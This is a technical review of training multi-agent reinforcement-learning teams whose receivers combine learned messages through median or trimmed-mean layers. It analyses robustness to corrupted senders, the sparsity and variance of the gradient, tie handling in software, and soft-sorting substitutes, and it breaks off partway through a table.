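# Training communicating agents end to end through median and trimmed-mean layers

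## Learned messages and the ways a receiver can combine them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one reward and learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each agent normally sees only part of its environment. Two cars on different streets, for example, each see only the cells around them. The team therefore does better if its members can send each other messages. Engineers used to fix the content of these messages by hand, but since 2016 many researchers have let the agents learn it, by joining the whole team into one neural network and training the messages together with the actions. A receiver usually averages the messages it gets, so one faulty or hostile sender can shift the result by any amount. Statistics offers more robust ways to combine numbers, such as the median and the trimmed mean, but a team that learns its messages through one of these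 gets a different training signal from a team that learns through an average.

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state that no agent sees in full. Agent $j$ receives an observation $o_j$, all agents choose actions, the actions move the world to a new state, and the team collects a reward $r$. Communication adds two steps in the middle:

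$$o_j \;\to\; m_j = e_\theta(o_j) \;\to\; c_i = A(\{m_j : j \neq i\}) \;\to\; a_i \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid o_i, c_i) \;\to\; r$$

The message encoder $e_\theta$ is the part of a sender's network that turns the sender's observation into a message, which is a vector. The aggregator $A$ combines all the messages that reach receiver $i$ into one vector $c_i$. The receiver policy $\pi_\phi$ picks an action from that vector and the receiver's own observation. Every agent is both a sender and a receiver. The aggregator is necessary because the receiver policy takes an input of fixed size, but the number of messages changes as cars enter and leave, and the order of the messages has no meaning.

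### How the training signal reaches the sender

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built the standard early example, a model called CommNet. They treated the team of $J$ agents as a single large network. Each agent encodes its view, broadcasts the resulting vector, and receives the average of what the others broadcast:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j\neq i} m_j$$

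The paper also refers to summed transmissions. Dividing the sum by $J-1$ keeps its scale steady when the number of agents changes. The agents can repeat the exchange for several rounds, and a final layer then outputs the probability of each action.

Every operation from the observations to those probabilities has a derivative, so ordinary backpropagation can run the whole way back. Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the training loss at receiver $i$. The part of its gradient that reaches the encoder through sender $j$ is

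$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial c_i}\cdot\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial m_j}\cdot\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the derivative of the receiver's loss with respect to the combined message, and the last is the derivative of the sender's message with respect to the encoder's parameters. The middle factor comes from the aggregator. Its entries, called gradient weights, are the derivatives of the aggregator's output with respect to one sender's values. Under CommNet's average, each sender has a gradient weight of $1/(J-1)$ in every coordinate, whatever the messages contain. A median sets most of the weights to zero at any one step.

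The loss can come from labels, where a supervisor knows the right action, or from reward alone. With reward alone, CommNet is trained by policy gradient, which raises the log-probability of the actions taken in proportion to how far the later reward exceeded a learned baseline. The reward only multiplies the gradient, so training doesn't require differentiating the environment, but the gradient estimates are noisier. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested both kinds of training in a game where five agents, drawn from a pool of 500, must each pull a different one of five levers while knowing only their own identity. Measured by the share of distinct levers pulled, CommNet scored 0.99 with labels and 0.94 with reward alone, against 0.59 without communication. In a simulated junction with up to ten cars, communication cut the share of runs with a collision from 20.6% to 2.2% for simple feed-forward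 agents.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) proposed a related method, DIAL, in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. DIAL sends error derivatives back through communication channels that may be noisy. Gradients pass between agents only during training. After deployment, each agent runs on its own and the agents exchange only messages.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean

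Most later systems kept some kind of average. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes weighted or unweighted sums over all incoming messages as the popular choice. The weighted version is often attention, in which the network computes each message's weight from its content. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) still compares only attention and the plain mean, on battles in the game StarCraft. Attention won on the hardest map, but on two others the plain mean matched it once messages could travel over enough hops. Attention gives little protection against a corrupted sender, meaning a team member whose messages are faulty or chosen by an attacker, because a sender that is free to choose its message can often raise the message's weight along with its value.

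The robust alternatives start by sorting. Take one coordinate of the messages, with values $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and write the sorted values as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$. The value at a given rank, $x_{(r)}$, is an order statistic. Then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad \text{median} = x_{(\lceil n/2\rceil)}, \qquad \text{trimmed mean} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{r=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(r)}$$

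The trimmed mean of $n$ values drops the $k$ smallest and $k$ largest and averages the rest, with $2k < n$. When $n$ is even, the median here is the lower of the middle two values, as in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026), a paper on combining gradients from many machines. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything.) Other texts average the middle two. For vector messages, the receiver applies the rule to each coordinate separately, hence the name coordinate-wise median.

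The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of inputs that must be corrupted to move an aggregator's output without limit:

$$\varepsilon^*(A) = \min\left\{\frac{q}{n} \;:\; \sup_{x'} \left|A(x') - A(x)\right| = \infty\right\}$$

where $x'$ ranges over all inputs that differ from $x$ in at most $q$ entries. The mean breaks with a single bad input, so its breakdown point is $1/n$. For the trimmed mean it is $(k+1)/n$, and for the median $\lceil n/2\rceil/n$, about one half.

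Suppose a receiver gets the five scalar messages 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 9.0, and the last one is corrupted. The other four average 1.05.

| Messages received | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 9.0 | 2.64 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 900 | 180.84 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, −9.0 | −0.96 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 900, 900 | 360.58 | 1.1 | 300.70 |

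With one corrupted sender, the median cannot leave the interval from 1.0 to 1.1, and the trimmed mean stays between 0.97 and 1.13. The last row has two corrupted senders out of five, which is the breakdown point of the trimmed mean at $k=1$. In the third row, the attacker moves the median by 0.1 by switching sides, so its influence is bounded but not zero. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of trimmed means in general, that corrupted values inside the accepted range can still add a systematic bias.

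Real messages are vectors and often have limits on their size, which adds two qualifications. For gradient aggregation, *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) proves an error bound for the coordinate-wise median that grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. This is a worst-case bound, but it is a reason to keep messages short. If the channel clips every value to a fixed range, no sender can move even the mean without limit, so the breakdown point no longer distinguishes the aggregators. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studied that situation by combining the class probabilities of 17 image classifiers, four of them corrupted. Under the worst attack on the CIFAR-10 image set, the trimmed mean (27.2% accuracy) and the median (27.8%) did only slightly better than the mean (24.6%).

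### At deployment only, or in training too

Training a team with a mean and swapping in a median or trimmed mean after training takes less computation than training with the robust aggregator. Dhasade and colleagues did this with a network structured like a CommNet receiver. One small network encodes each classifier's output, an average combines the codes, and a second network predicts the label from the result. They trained it on labels using the average and substituted the trimmed mean only after training, because computing it during their adversarial training would have taken too much computation. On the CIFAR-100 image set, without adversarial training, the swap raised worst-case accuracy from 47.4% to 67.0%. On CIFAR-10 and a set of news texts, it added at most one percentage point.

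There is a reason to expect less from the swap in a team of agents. The guarantee behind it says that the squared distance between the trimmed mean and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest inputs, with

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

for $f$ corrupted inputs out of $n$. With $n=17$ and $f=4$, $\kappa$ is about 3.9. This is a useful promise when the honest inputs agree, as classifiers looking at the same picture often do. Agents with partial observations look at different things, and they communicate precisely because of that. Their honest messages can differ widely, and then the guarantee permits a large error.

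In CommNet's junction task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most of the trained cars' communication vectors were close to zero, and that a few distinct ones appeared when a car stood in particular places. They suggest that the shared channel may explain the near-zero vectors, since messages are hard to understand when every car sends at once. This is a sensible code when the receiver averages its messages. If eight of nine senders transmit 0 and the ninth transmits 5, the mean is 0.56, and the receiver policy can learn to react to it. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean with $k=1$. Nobody has tested this on CommNet, but the arithmetic strongly suggests that a robust aggregator added after training would remove a lone warning along with a lone corrupted message, because it cannot distinguish the two.

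If the median were present during training, that code would earn no reward, because the warning would never reach the receiver. Only information that survives the aggregator can improve the receiver's actions, so training can favour encoders that encode information in a way that survives. One example is a redundant code, in which several senders transmit the same information. This is possible only if several agents have seen the same thing or have passed it on in an earlier round.

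The best sign that encoders adapt to an aggregator comes from the mean. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) gave each agent one of several labels and asked it how many others had the same one. They expected the mean to lose information once there were more labels than numbers in a message. With 24 labels and 16 numbers, teams trained through a mean still scored 0.993 out of 1, while teams trained through attention scored 0.847. The researchers also examined the learned code in a smaller version with three agents, eight labels and four numbers per message. The agents used only two of the four numbers and spread the labels along a curve, roughly exponential in one number and logarithmic in the other. Almost every pair of labels on that curve has its own midpoint, so a receiver can recover both messages from their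 average. The analysis covers only this small setting and no code trained through attention, but it is hard to see why agents would arrive at this curve unless averaging had shaped it.

### What has been tested

Searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no experiment that trains message encoders through a median or trimmed mean and compares them with encoders trained through a mean. The searches did not cover collaborative perception, where vehicles or robots share sensor features, so such an experiment may exist there. The survey of robust communication methods in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists detectors, message restoration, adversarial training and several other defences, but no median or trimmed-mean layer.

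*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) comes close to this approach, but it takes the median of actions rather than messages. Each agent trains on small random subsets of its messages, with no attacker present. At deployment, the agent computes an action for every subset and takes the coordinate-wise median of those actions, or a majority vote if actions are discrete. With eight incoming messages and subsets of two, there are 28 subsets. If two senders are corrupted, 15 subsets remain clean, which is just enough for the median. The method assumes that honest messages give the receiver overlapping information. No gradient passes through the median, and the messages in the two main test environments followed fixed protocols.

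Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, train through a combiner that multiplies the probability estimates drawn from each message. Their attacker may disturb every channel, but only by a small bounded amount, and the encoders they train are on the receiving side. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, does not change the trained policy. Instead, a detector scores each traffic-signal agent for suspicious behaviour, and the system can then cut the links to those it flags. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that training against attacks spreads communication more evenly over the channels. This fits the idea that pressure during training changes how a team communicates, though the pressure there came from an adversary and not from the aggregator. Trimmed means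 in Byzantine-resilient reinforcement learning, as in the work that *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* sets out to improve, filter the network parameters that agents exchange while learning, not learned messages.

The closest substitutes are networks for point clouds and graphs. A point-cloud network classifies a shape from a set of points measured on its surface. It runs the same small encoder on every point, pools the results into one vector and passes that vector to a classifier. A graph network does the same with the neighbours of each node. Sukhbaatar and colleagues described CommNet as an instance of a graph network and its averaging step as pooling. Several questions about gradients therefore carry over, such as which inputs receive a training signal when the pooling step is a median.

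Teams of agents differ from point clouds first in size. A point cloud often has about a thousand points, many of them near-copies of their neighbours, so trimming one value at each end loses almost no information. In a small team, the same trimming removes two messages out of five, and either may have been the only one with the relevant information. Second, point-cloud classifiers learn from labels, which give a definite error for each example, while agents mostly learn from reward, so their gradient is noisy as well as sparse. Finally, a classifier produces a single output for each input, whereas an agent misled at one step acts on the error, and its action changes what its teammates observe and therefore what the honest ones send next. An aggregator that bounds the damage to a single combined message therefore puts no comparable bound on the damage over an episode.

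## The gradient through a median or trimmed mean

The derivative of an order statistic is simple. Take one coordinate of the messages and suppose that no two of the $n$ values are equal. A small enough change to any of them leaves their order as it was, so the value at rank $r$ still comes from the same sender. The derivative of $x_{(r)}$ is therefore 1 with respect to that sender's value and 0 with respect to all the others. The median is one order statistic and the trimmed mean is an average of several, so their gradient weights $w_j = \partial A/\partial x_j$ follow directly:

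$$w_j^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad w_j^{\text{median}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \text{ has the middle rank} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad w_j^{\text{trimmed}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n-2k} & \text{if } k < \text{rank}(j) \le n-k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The middle formula is for odd $n$. When $n$ is even, taking the lower of the two middle values still gives one sender a weight of 1, while averaging the two gives each of them one half. For the five messages of the running example, the weights are:

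| Aggregator | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1, as it does in general. If every sender's value rises by $t$, the output of each of these aggregators also rises by $t$, so $A(x + t\mathbf{1}) = A(x) + t$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives $\sum_j w_j = 1$. The median therefore passes the receiver's whole gradient to one sender. A constant that a shared encoder adds to every message gets the same gradient through all three aggregators.

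Other robust averages have similar weights. *Deep Declarative Networks* (Gould, Hartley and Campbell, 2019) derives the gradients of several pooling layers for image and point-cloud networks. In two of these layers, inputs within a fixed distance of the pooled value share the weight equally and the rest get none. The number of inputs that share the weight can change at every step, whereas a trimmed mean always keeps $n-2k$.

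Most measurements of such sparse gradients come from max pooling, which selects the largest value rather than the median. *MatConvNet* (2014), which describes a software library for image networks, writes max pooling as multiplication by a matrix of zeros and ones that depends on the input, so the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of that matrix. A median layer has the same form, with the ones in different places. *Minimal Effort Back Propagation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) counted the nonzero gradients behind max pooling over blocks of four values, in a small image network after one training iteration. With sigmoid units, 25% of the gradients were nonzero in both convolutional layers, as expected when one value in four is selected. With ReLU units, which have zero output and zero derivative for every negative input, 23% and 3% were nonzero.

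The zero gradients from the pooling step can combine with zeros elsewhere in the network, and with a median this can block the gradient through a coordinate completely. This happens when the message encoder ends in a ReLU and more than half of the senders output exactly zero in that coordinate. The median is then zero, and its gradient goes to a sender whose ReLU is off, so no encoder parameter receives any gradient through that coordinate. A mean would still pass gradient to the senders with nonzero values. CommNet's messages are mostly near zero, which suggests that this could easily happen. A linear last layer in the encoder avoids it.

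### When two senders swap ranks

The median and the trimmed mean are continuous functions of the messages, but their gradient weights are not. In the running example, let the sender at 1.3 lower its value while the other four stay where they are:

| Value of the moving sender | Median | Its weight under the median | Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Its weight under the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.133 | 1/3 |
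| 1.12 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.073 | 1/3 |
| 1.08 | 1.08 | 1 | 1.060 | 1/3 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.017 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.967 | 0 |

As the moving sender's value falls from 1.12 to 1.08, the median changes by only 0.02, but that sender's weight goes from 0 to 1. Below 1.0, the weight passes to another sender. The trimmed mean's weights switch less often, because they change only when two values swap places across the boundary between kept and dropped values, and each weight then changes by one third instead of 1.

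A weight of 1 is therefore accurate only over a short distance. The sender at 1.1 sets the median while it stays between 1.0 and 1.3, and moving it past either value has no further effect on the median. Suppose the five senders have separate parameters and the receiver's loss would fall if the combined value rose to 2. Gradient descent first raises the sender at 1.1. Once that sender passes 1.3, the sender that was at 1.3 becomes the median and starts to rise. The two then overtake each other in turn until both are near 2. The median gets close to 2, but the senders at 0.8 and 1.0, two of the four honest ones, receive no gradient and learn nothing.

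These jumps do not bias training if ties have probability zero and the rest of the network is well behaved. The median has bounded slopes and lacks a derivative only at ties, so under those conditions the average of the computed gradients over many episodes equals the gradient of the average loss. Different episodes also switch senders at different parameter values, which smooths the average loss. The jumps do add noise, because two nearly identical episodes can send the whole gradient to different senders. Smooth approximations to sorting instead shift the weight gradually from one sender to another.

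### Ties, and what software returns

At an exact tie there is no single derivative. The usual generalisation is the Clarke Jacobian, which Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, applies to max pooling. It collects the limits of the ordinary derivative along all sequences of differentiable points that approach the tie, and adds every weighted average of those limits:

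$$\text{Jac}^c A(x) = \text{conv}\left\{ \lim_{i\to\infty} \text{Jac}\, A(x_i) \;:\; x_i \to x,\; A \text{ differentiable at } x_i \right\}$$

For the maximum, this set contains every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the tied largest inputs. The median with odd $n$ works the same way. If several senders tie at the middle value, an arbitrarily small change can put any one of them in the middle rank, so the set contains every division of the weight among them. In a trimmed mean, only a tie across the cut-off matters. Senders inside the cut-off that are not part of the tie each keep their weight of $1/(n-2k)$, and the tied senders divide the remaining weight.

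A program has to return one element of this set. According to *Autograd mechanics*, a page in the documentation of the neural-network library PyTorch, the library uses the generalised gradient with the smallest norm where a function is locally convex or concave. When two senders tie at the middle of an odd number of values, the median is locally either the larger or the smaller of the two, so this rule would give each of them one half. But a receiver takes the median across senders separately for each coordinate, so it needs the version of the function that works along one axis, which returns the median's position as well as its value. According to the PyTorch page *torch.median*, the position returned at a tie depends on the device, and the gradients may not be reproducible. A reply in the forum thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim* explains that the minimum behaves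 the same way, because a function that returns one position has to send the whole gradient there. A related function that doesn't return positions splits the gradient.

The same documentation defines the median of an even number of values as the lower of the middle two and recommends a separate quantile function for their average. A team should use the same definition throughout, because any value between the middle two minimises the sum of absolute distances to the messages, and Gould and colleagues warn that a layer with several solutions can oscillate in training unless it chooses among them consistently.

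Ties are more common on real hardware than the theory suggests, because limited precision rounds different numbers to the same value. Boustany compared two tie rules for max pooling in the image classifier VGG11, one sending the gradient to the first tied input and the other splitting it evenly. The choice of rule changed the gradient by more than a set threshold in none of the mini-batches at 64-bit precision, 47% at 32-bit, and all of them at 16-bit. But realistic rules made no difference to the training loss or test accuracy. Training became unstable only under artificial rules that multiplied the tie-breaking term by 1,000 or more.

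The rule for dividing weight between tied agents also matters little when they share an encoder. The most natural tie occurs when two agents see the same thing and send the same message. Their derivatives with respect to the shared parameters are then identical, so any division of the weight gives the same update. The rule does matter if the two agents have separate parameters, because a program that always picks the first position would keep training the same agent.

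### Noise in the gradient of a shared encoder

Concentrating the gradient on one sender removes the benefit of averaging. The following derivation shows by how much. Let $g_j$ be the gradient that one parameter of a shared encoder would receive through sender $j$ in one coordinate if $j$ had all the weight. The parameter actually receives $G = \sum_j w_j g_j$. Assume that the $g_j$ are independent of each other and of the weights, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Since the weights sum to 1, the expected value of $G$ is $\mu$ under every aggregator. The variance is

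$$\text{Var}(G) = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j w_j^2\Big] = \begin{cases} \sigma^2/n & \text{mean} \\ \sigma^2/(n-2k) & \text{trimmed mean} \\ \sigma^2 & \text{median, odd } n \end{cases}$$

| Messages received | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5, k = 1 | 0.20 σ² | 0.33 σ² | σ² |
| n = 11, k = 2 | 0.09 σ² | 0.14 σ² | σ² |
| n = 51, k = 10 | 0.02 σ² | 0.03 σ² | σ² |

With five messages, a median needs five times as many training samples as a mean for the same gradient noise. With 51 messages, it needs 51 times as many. A trimmed mean that drops about 40% of those 51 messages needs only 1.6 times as many samples as the mean. This is a strong argument for the trimmed mean in larger teams, provided that $k$ is large enough for the expected number of corrupted senders.

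The median is much less noisy than its gradient. In large samples from a normal distribution, the median's variance is only about 1.57 times that of the mean. Every message helps determine which value is in the middle, but only through its rank, and ranks have zero derivative almost everywhere.

The assumptions behind the table are unlikely to hold exactly. Independence between senders fails because all the $g_j$ contain the same factor, the derivative of the receiver's loss with respect to the combined message. Agents may also see similar things. If every pair of senders has correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes

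$$\text{Var}(G) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j w_j^2\right]$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, the variance is $0.60\sigma^2$ for the mean, $0.67\sigma^2$ for the trimmed mean and $\sigma^2$ for the median, so the median's variance is 1.7 times the mean's rather than five times. The difference disappears as $\rho$ approaches 1.

The other assumption, that the weights are independent of the gradients, also fails, and more samples cannot fix this. The middle rank goes to a sender with a typical message, so an agent that reports an unusual observation will often be at an extreme, with weight 0. For interchangeable senders, the expected gradient is $\mu + n\,\text{Cov}(w_j, g_j)$, and the covariance is not zero if typical and unusual observations require different changes to the encoder. This is still the correct gradient for a team that communicates through a median, but it contains little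 information about how to encode rare events.

### Different senders in different coordinates

The variance above is for a single coordinate. In a message of $d$ numbers, the median makes a separate selection for each coordinate. If the selections were independent and each sender were equally likely to be selected, as *Adaptive Signal Variances* (2020) assumes for max pooling over independent, identically distributed inputs, a receiver's gradient would reach an average of $n(1-(1-1/n)^d)$ different senders per step. For five senders and 16 coordinates this is 4.9, so almost every sender would receive some gradient.

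How much this reduces the noise depends on the parameter. A weight in the last layer of the encoder affects only one coordinate and gets no benefit. A weight in an earlier layer affects all of them. Suppose the gradients that such a weight receives through two coordinates of the same sender have correlation $r$, and different senders are independent. The variance under the median, divided by the variance under the mean, is then

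$$\frac{n + (d-1)r}{1 + (d-1)r}$$

For $n=5$ and $d=16$, this ratio is 5 when $r=0$, about 1.5 when $r=0.5$, and 1.25 when $r=1$. The two lower values depend on the coordinates selecting different senders. If the same sender is in the middle in every coordinate, the ratio is 5 for any $r$.

In point-cloud networks, different coordinates often select the same points. *DG-MVP* (2025) counted how many of 1,024 input points max pooling selects in at least one coordinate, and found about 95 for PointNet++, 151 for DGCNN and 221 for GDANet. If each coordinate selected a point independently and uniformly at random, about 100 coordinates would be enough to select 95 different points, and these networks usually pool many more coordinates than that. Accuracy on shapes from unfamiliar sources rose with the number of points selected, but the three networks also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence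 that the selection itself improved accuracy. The number of coordinates that a point determines is also an imperfect measure of its importance, because one coordinate can matter much more to the classifier than another. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018) removed the points that determined the most coordinates, and even with a recount after every removal, this identified influential points less well than the paper's own saliency score.

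Messages could overlap less or more than this. Max pooling selects points with extreme features, and a distinctive point can be extreme in many coordinates at once, whereas a median selects a sender often only if it is typical in many coordinates. If agents see different things and each coordinate encodes a different aspect of what they see, the middle sender will probably vary across coordinates. If most agents have nothing to report and send nearly the same vector, the selection depends on tiny differences between them.

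### Senders that receive no signal

A sender with its own parameters that is at an extreme in every coordinate at every step has a gradient weight of zero throughout. Nothing in the receivers' losses then changes its encoder, so it stays at the extreme unless the others move towards it. The zero is correct as a statement about small changes, since the sender at 9.0 could go to 8.5 without any effect on the median. A change to 1.05 would have an effect, but the gradient contains no information about a change of that size. (A corrupted sender that searches for a harmful message by following the gradient meets the same zero.)

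A sender can learn very slowly even if its value isn't always at the extreme. Suppose four senders draw their values from a standard normal distribution and a fifth has the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. By numerical calculation, the fifth sender's value is the median in about 0.8% of steps, compared with 20% if it had no offset. The trimmed mean with $k=1$ keeps it in about 5% of steps instead of 60%. The random initial values of separate encoders could be enough to produce an offset of this size. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) makes a similar point about max pooling in audio networks, where training can be unstable and sensitive to its starting point because unselected inputs contribute nothing to the update.

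*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) measured what this does to a trained network. The network learned to find sounds in ten-second recordings from labels that listed which sounds a recording contained but not when they occurred. It gave each short frame a probability, and a pooling function combined these probabilities. Under max pooling, only the highest frame received a gradient, and the trained network found 27.7% of the one-second segments that contained a sound, compared with 48.5% under average pooling. But average pooling also gave a gradient to frames unrelated to the label. Only 36.0% of the segments it marked were correct, compared with 49.0% for max pooling, and its overall error rate was higher (105.9% compared with 84.7%).

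A sparse gradient can therefore miss inputs that deserve credit, while a dense one can credit inputs that don't. Training agents through a mean can also credit undeserving senders, because each receives an equal share of the gradient even though perhaps only one of them caused the outcome. The maximum gives its whole gradient to the frame with the strongest evidence. A median's gradient is just as sparse but goes to the most typical input, so it is hard to see why it would assign credit better than the mean's equal shares.

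Parameter sharing prevents the worst case, in which an agent keeps its initial parameters. If all agents use one encoder, a gradient that arrives through any of them updates the encoder for all. The encoder's response to particular observations can still go untrained. If the message for "obstacle ahead" is always at an extreme, no gradient reaches the encoder through that message, whichever agent sends it, and the message changes only as a side effect of training on other observations.

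Parameter sharing can also be incomplete. Sukhbaatar and colleagues shared CommNet's parameters across agents, but in the lever game the encoder was a table with 500 rows of 128 numbers, one row for each agent's identity, so each row was in effect a private set of parameters. However, CommNet uses an agent's internal state both as its message and as an input to its own next computation. If no receiver's median ever selected an agent, that agent's row would still learn from the agent's own actions, but it would learn what helps the agent itself and not which messages would help its teammates.

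A sender usually has several receivers, but when messages are broadcast, those receivers mostly select the same senders, so having several does little to spread the gradient. In a team of six, each agent takes the median of the other five messages. If the six values in one coordinate are ranked from lowest to highest, the three lowest agents all select the agent at rank 4, and the three highest all select the agent at rank 3. These two agents receive the whole team's gradient in that coordinate. Under a trimmed mean with $k=1$, the four middle agents share the gradient and the lowest and highest get none. If agents receive messages only from their neighbours, the sets of messages differ more, and so can the middle senders. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested a variant of CommNet with this restriction.

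### Several rounds, and learning from reward

CommNet's agents exchange messages more than once before they act, and the extra rounds change where the gradient can go. For one coordinate of the last combined message, the median sends the gradient to one sender. That sender's last message depends on its own earlier state and on the combined message it received in the previous round. The path through its earlier state leads back to its own observation. The path through the earlier combined message can lead to several senders, because a network layer normally mixes all $d$ coordinates of that message, and each coordinate had its own middle sender. A gradient that enters through one coordinate can therefore reach up to $d$ senders one round earlier. If each message is a single number, the gradient follows only one sender per round.

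A second round also lets the gradient reach an extreme sender's encoder if the sender's second message is in the middle, since its observation remains in its internal state. However, the jumps compound, because a swap of ranks in the first round changes the second-round messages and may cause another swap there. The computed gradient does not account for either swap.

The length of the gradient's path matters as well as its sparsity. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) compared recurrent text classifiers with and without a pooling layer over the sequence, using several pooling functions, including the maximum. Gradients flowed better in the models with pooling during the first epochs of training. Without pooling, the gradient has to pass back through every later step to reach an early word. The pooling layer gives it a direct route, even if only to a few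 words. Adding rounds of communication lengthens the route, so two or three rounds are probably safer than many.

Learning from reward adds noise to the factor that all senders have in common. Write $u$ for the derivative of the receiver's loss with respect to one coordinate of the combined message, and $h_j$ for the derivative of sender $j$'s message with respect to a shared parameter, so that $g_j = u h_j$. In a policy gradient, $u$ contains the reward minus a baseline and depends on a randomly sampled action. Let $u$ have mean $\bar u$ and variance $\tau^2$, and let the $h_j$ have mean $\mu_h$ and variance $s^2$, all independent of each other and of the weights. Then

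$$\text{Var}(G) = \tau^2\mu_h^2 + (\bar u^2 + \tau^2)\, s^2\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j w_j^2\Big]$$

The first term is the same for every aggregator. In the second, the reward noise $\tau^2$ multiplies the part that the aggregator controls. With five senders and $\bar u$, $\mu_h$ and $s$ all equal to 1, the variances without reward noise are 0.2 for the mean, 0.33 for the trimmed mean and 1 for the median. With $\tau^2 = 9$ they are 11, 12.3 and 19. The median's variance is now only 1.7 times the mean's, but the gap between them has grown from 0.8 to 8. The independence assumed here is a simplification, because real rewards and observations both depend on the state of the world.

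Noisy rewards are also worse for senders with separate parameters. A misleading reward moves every message a little through a mean, but through a median its whole effect on each coordinate goes to the middle sender, which may then end up at an extreme and receive few gradients. Smaller learning rates or larger batches reduce this risk. In the junction task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used batches of 288 episodes, and a car could hear up to nine others. A median over nine messages would need about 2,600 episodes per batch to match the mean's gradient noise if the senders' gradients were independent, or about 540 with the reward noise of the example above.

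## Soft sorting as a substitute in backpropagation

The median and the trimmed mean both apply fixed weights to sorted values. For one coordinate of the messages,

$$A(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{n} c_r\, x_{(r)} = c^\top P(x)\, x$$

For the median of five messages, $c = (0,0,1,0,0)$. For the trimmed mean with $k=1$, $c = (0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$. $P(x)$ is the permutation matrix that sorts the messages, so row $r$ has a single 1, in the column of the sender at rank $r$. The jumps in the gradient weights come from $P$, whose entries switch between 0 and 1 when two senders swap ranks. Soft sorting replaces the sorted values $P(x)x$ with an approximation that changes more smoothly. Applying the same $c$ to the soft-sorted values gives a soft median or trimmed mean. Soft-sorting methods differ in how they build the approximation, and some lose the protection against a corrupted sender.

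### Softmax-based sorting

The simplest method comes from Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020), in *SoftSort*. It sorts the messages in the ordinary way, measures how far each message is from the value at rank $r$, and turns these distances into weights with a softmax:

$$P_\tau[r,j] = \frac{\exp(-|x_{(r)}-x_j|/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-|x_{(r)}-x_k|/\tau)}$$

Each row sums to 1, so every soft-sorted value is a weighted average of the messages. The temperature $\tau$ has the same units as the messages, and a message's weight falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, for each additional $\tau$ of distance from the row's hard-sorted value. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the result approaches the hard sort, and for very large $\tau$ every soft-sorted value approaches the plain mean. Computing the full matrix takes $O(n^2)$ operations, but a median requires only the middle row, which takes $O(n)$ once the median is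 known.

NeuralSort, an earlier method by Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, doesn't sort first. It uses the fact that the median is the value with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$P_\tau[r,\cdot] = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(2r-n-1)\,x - S}{\tau}\right), \qquad S_j = \sum_k |x_j - x_k|$$

For the middle row with odd $n$, the first term is zero and only the total distances matter. Computing them takes $O(n^2)$ operations. The totals grow with the number of senders, so the same $\tau$ gives a harder selection in a larger team.

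The results below are for SoftSort's median on the running example. The mixing weights are the entries in the middle row of SoftSort's matrix. The gradient weights are the derivatives of the output with respect to each message, so they also include that message's effect on the mixing weights.

| SoftSort median | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 9.0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1, mixing weights | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.08 |
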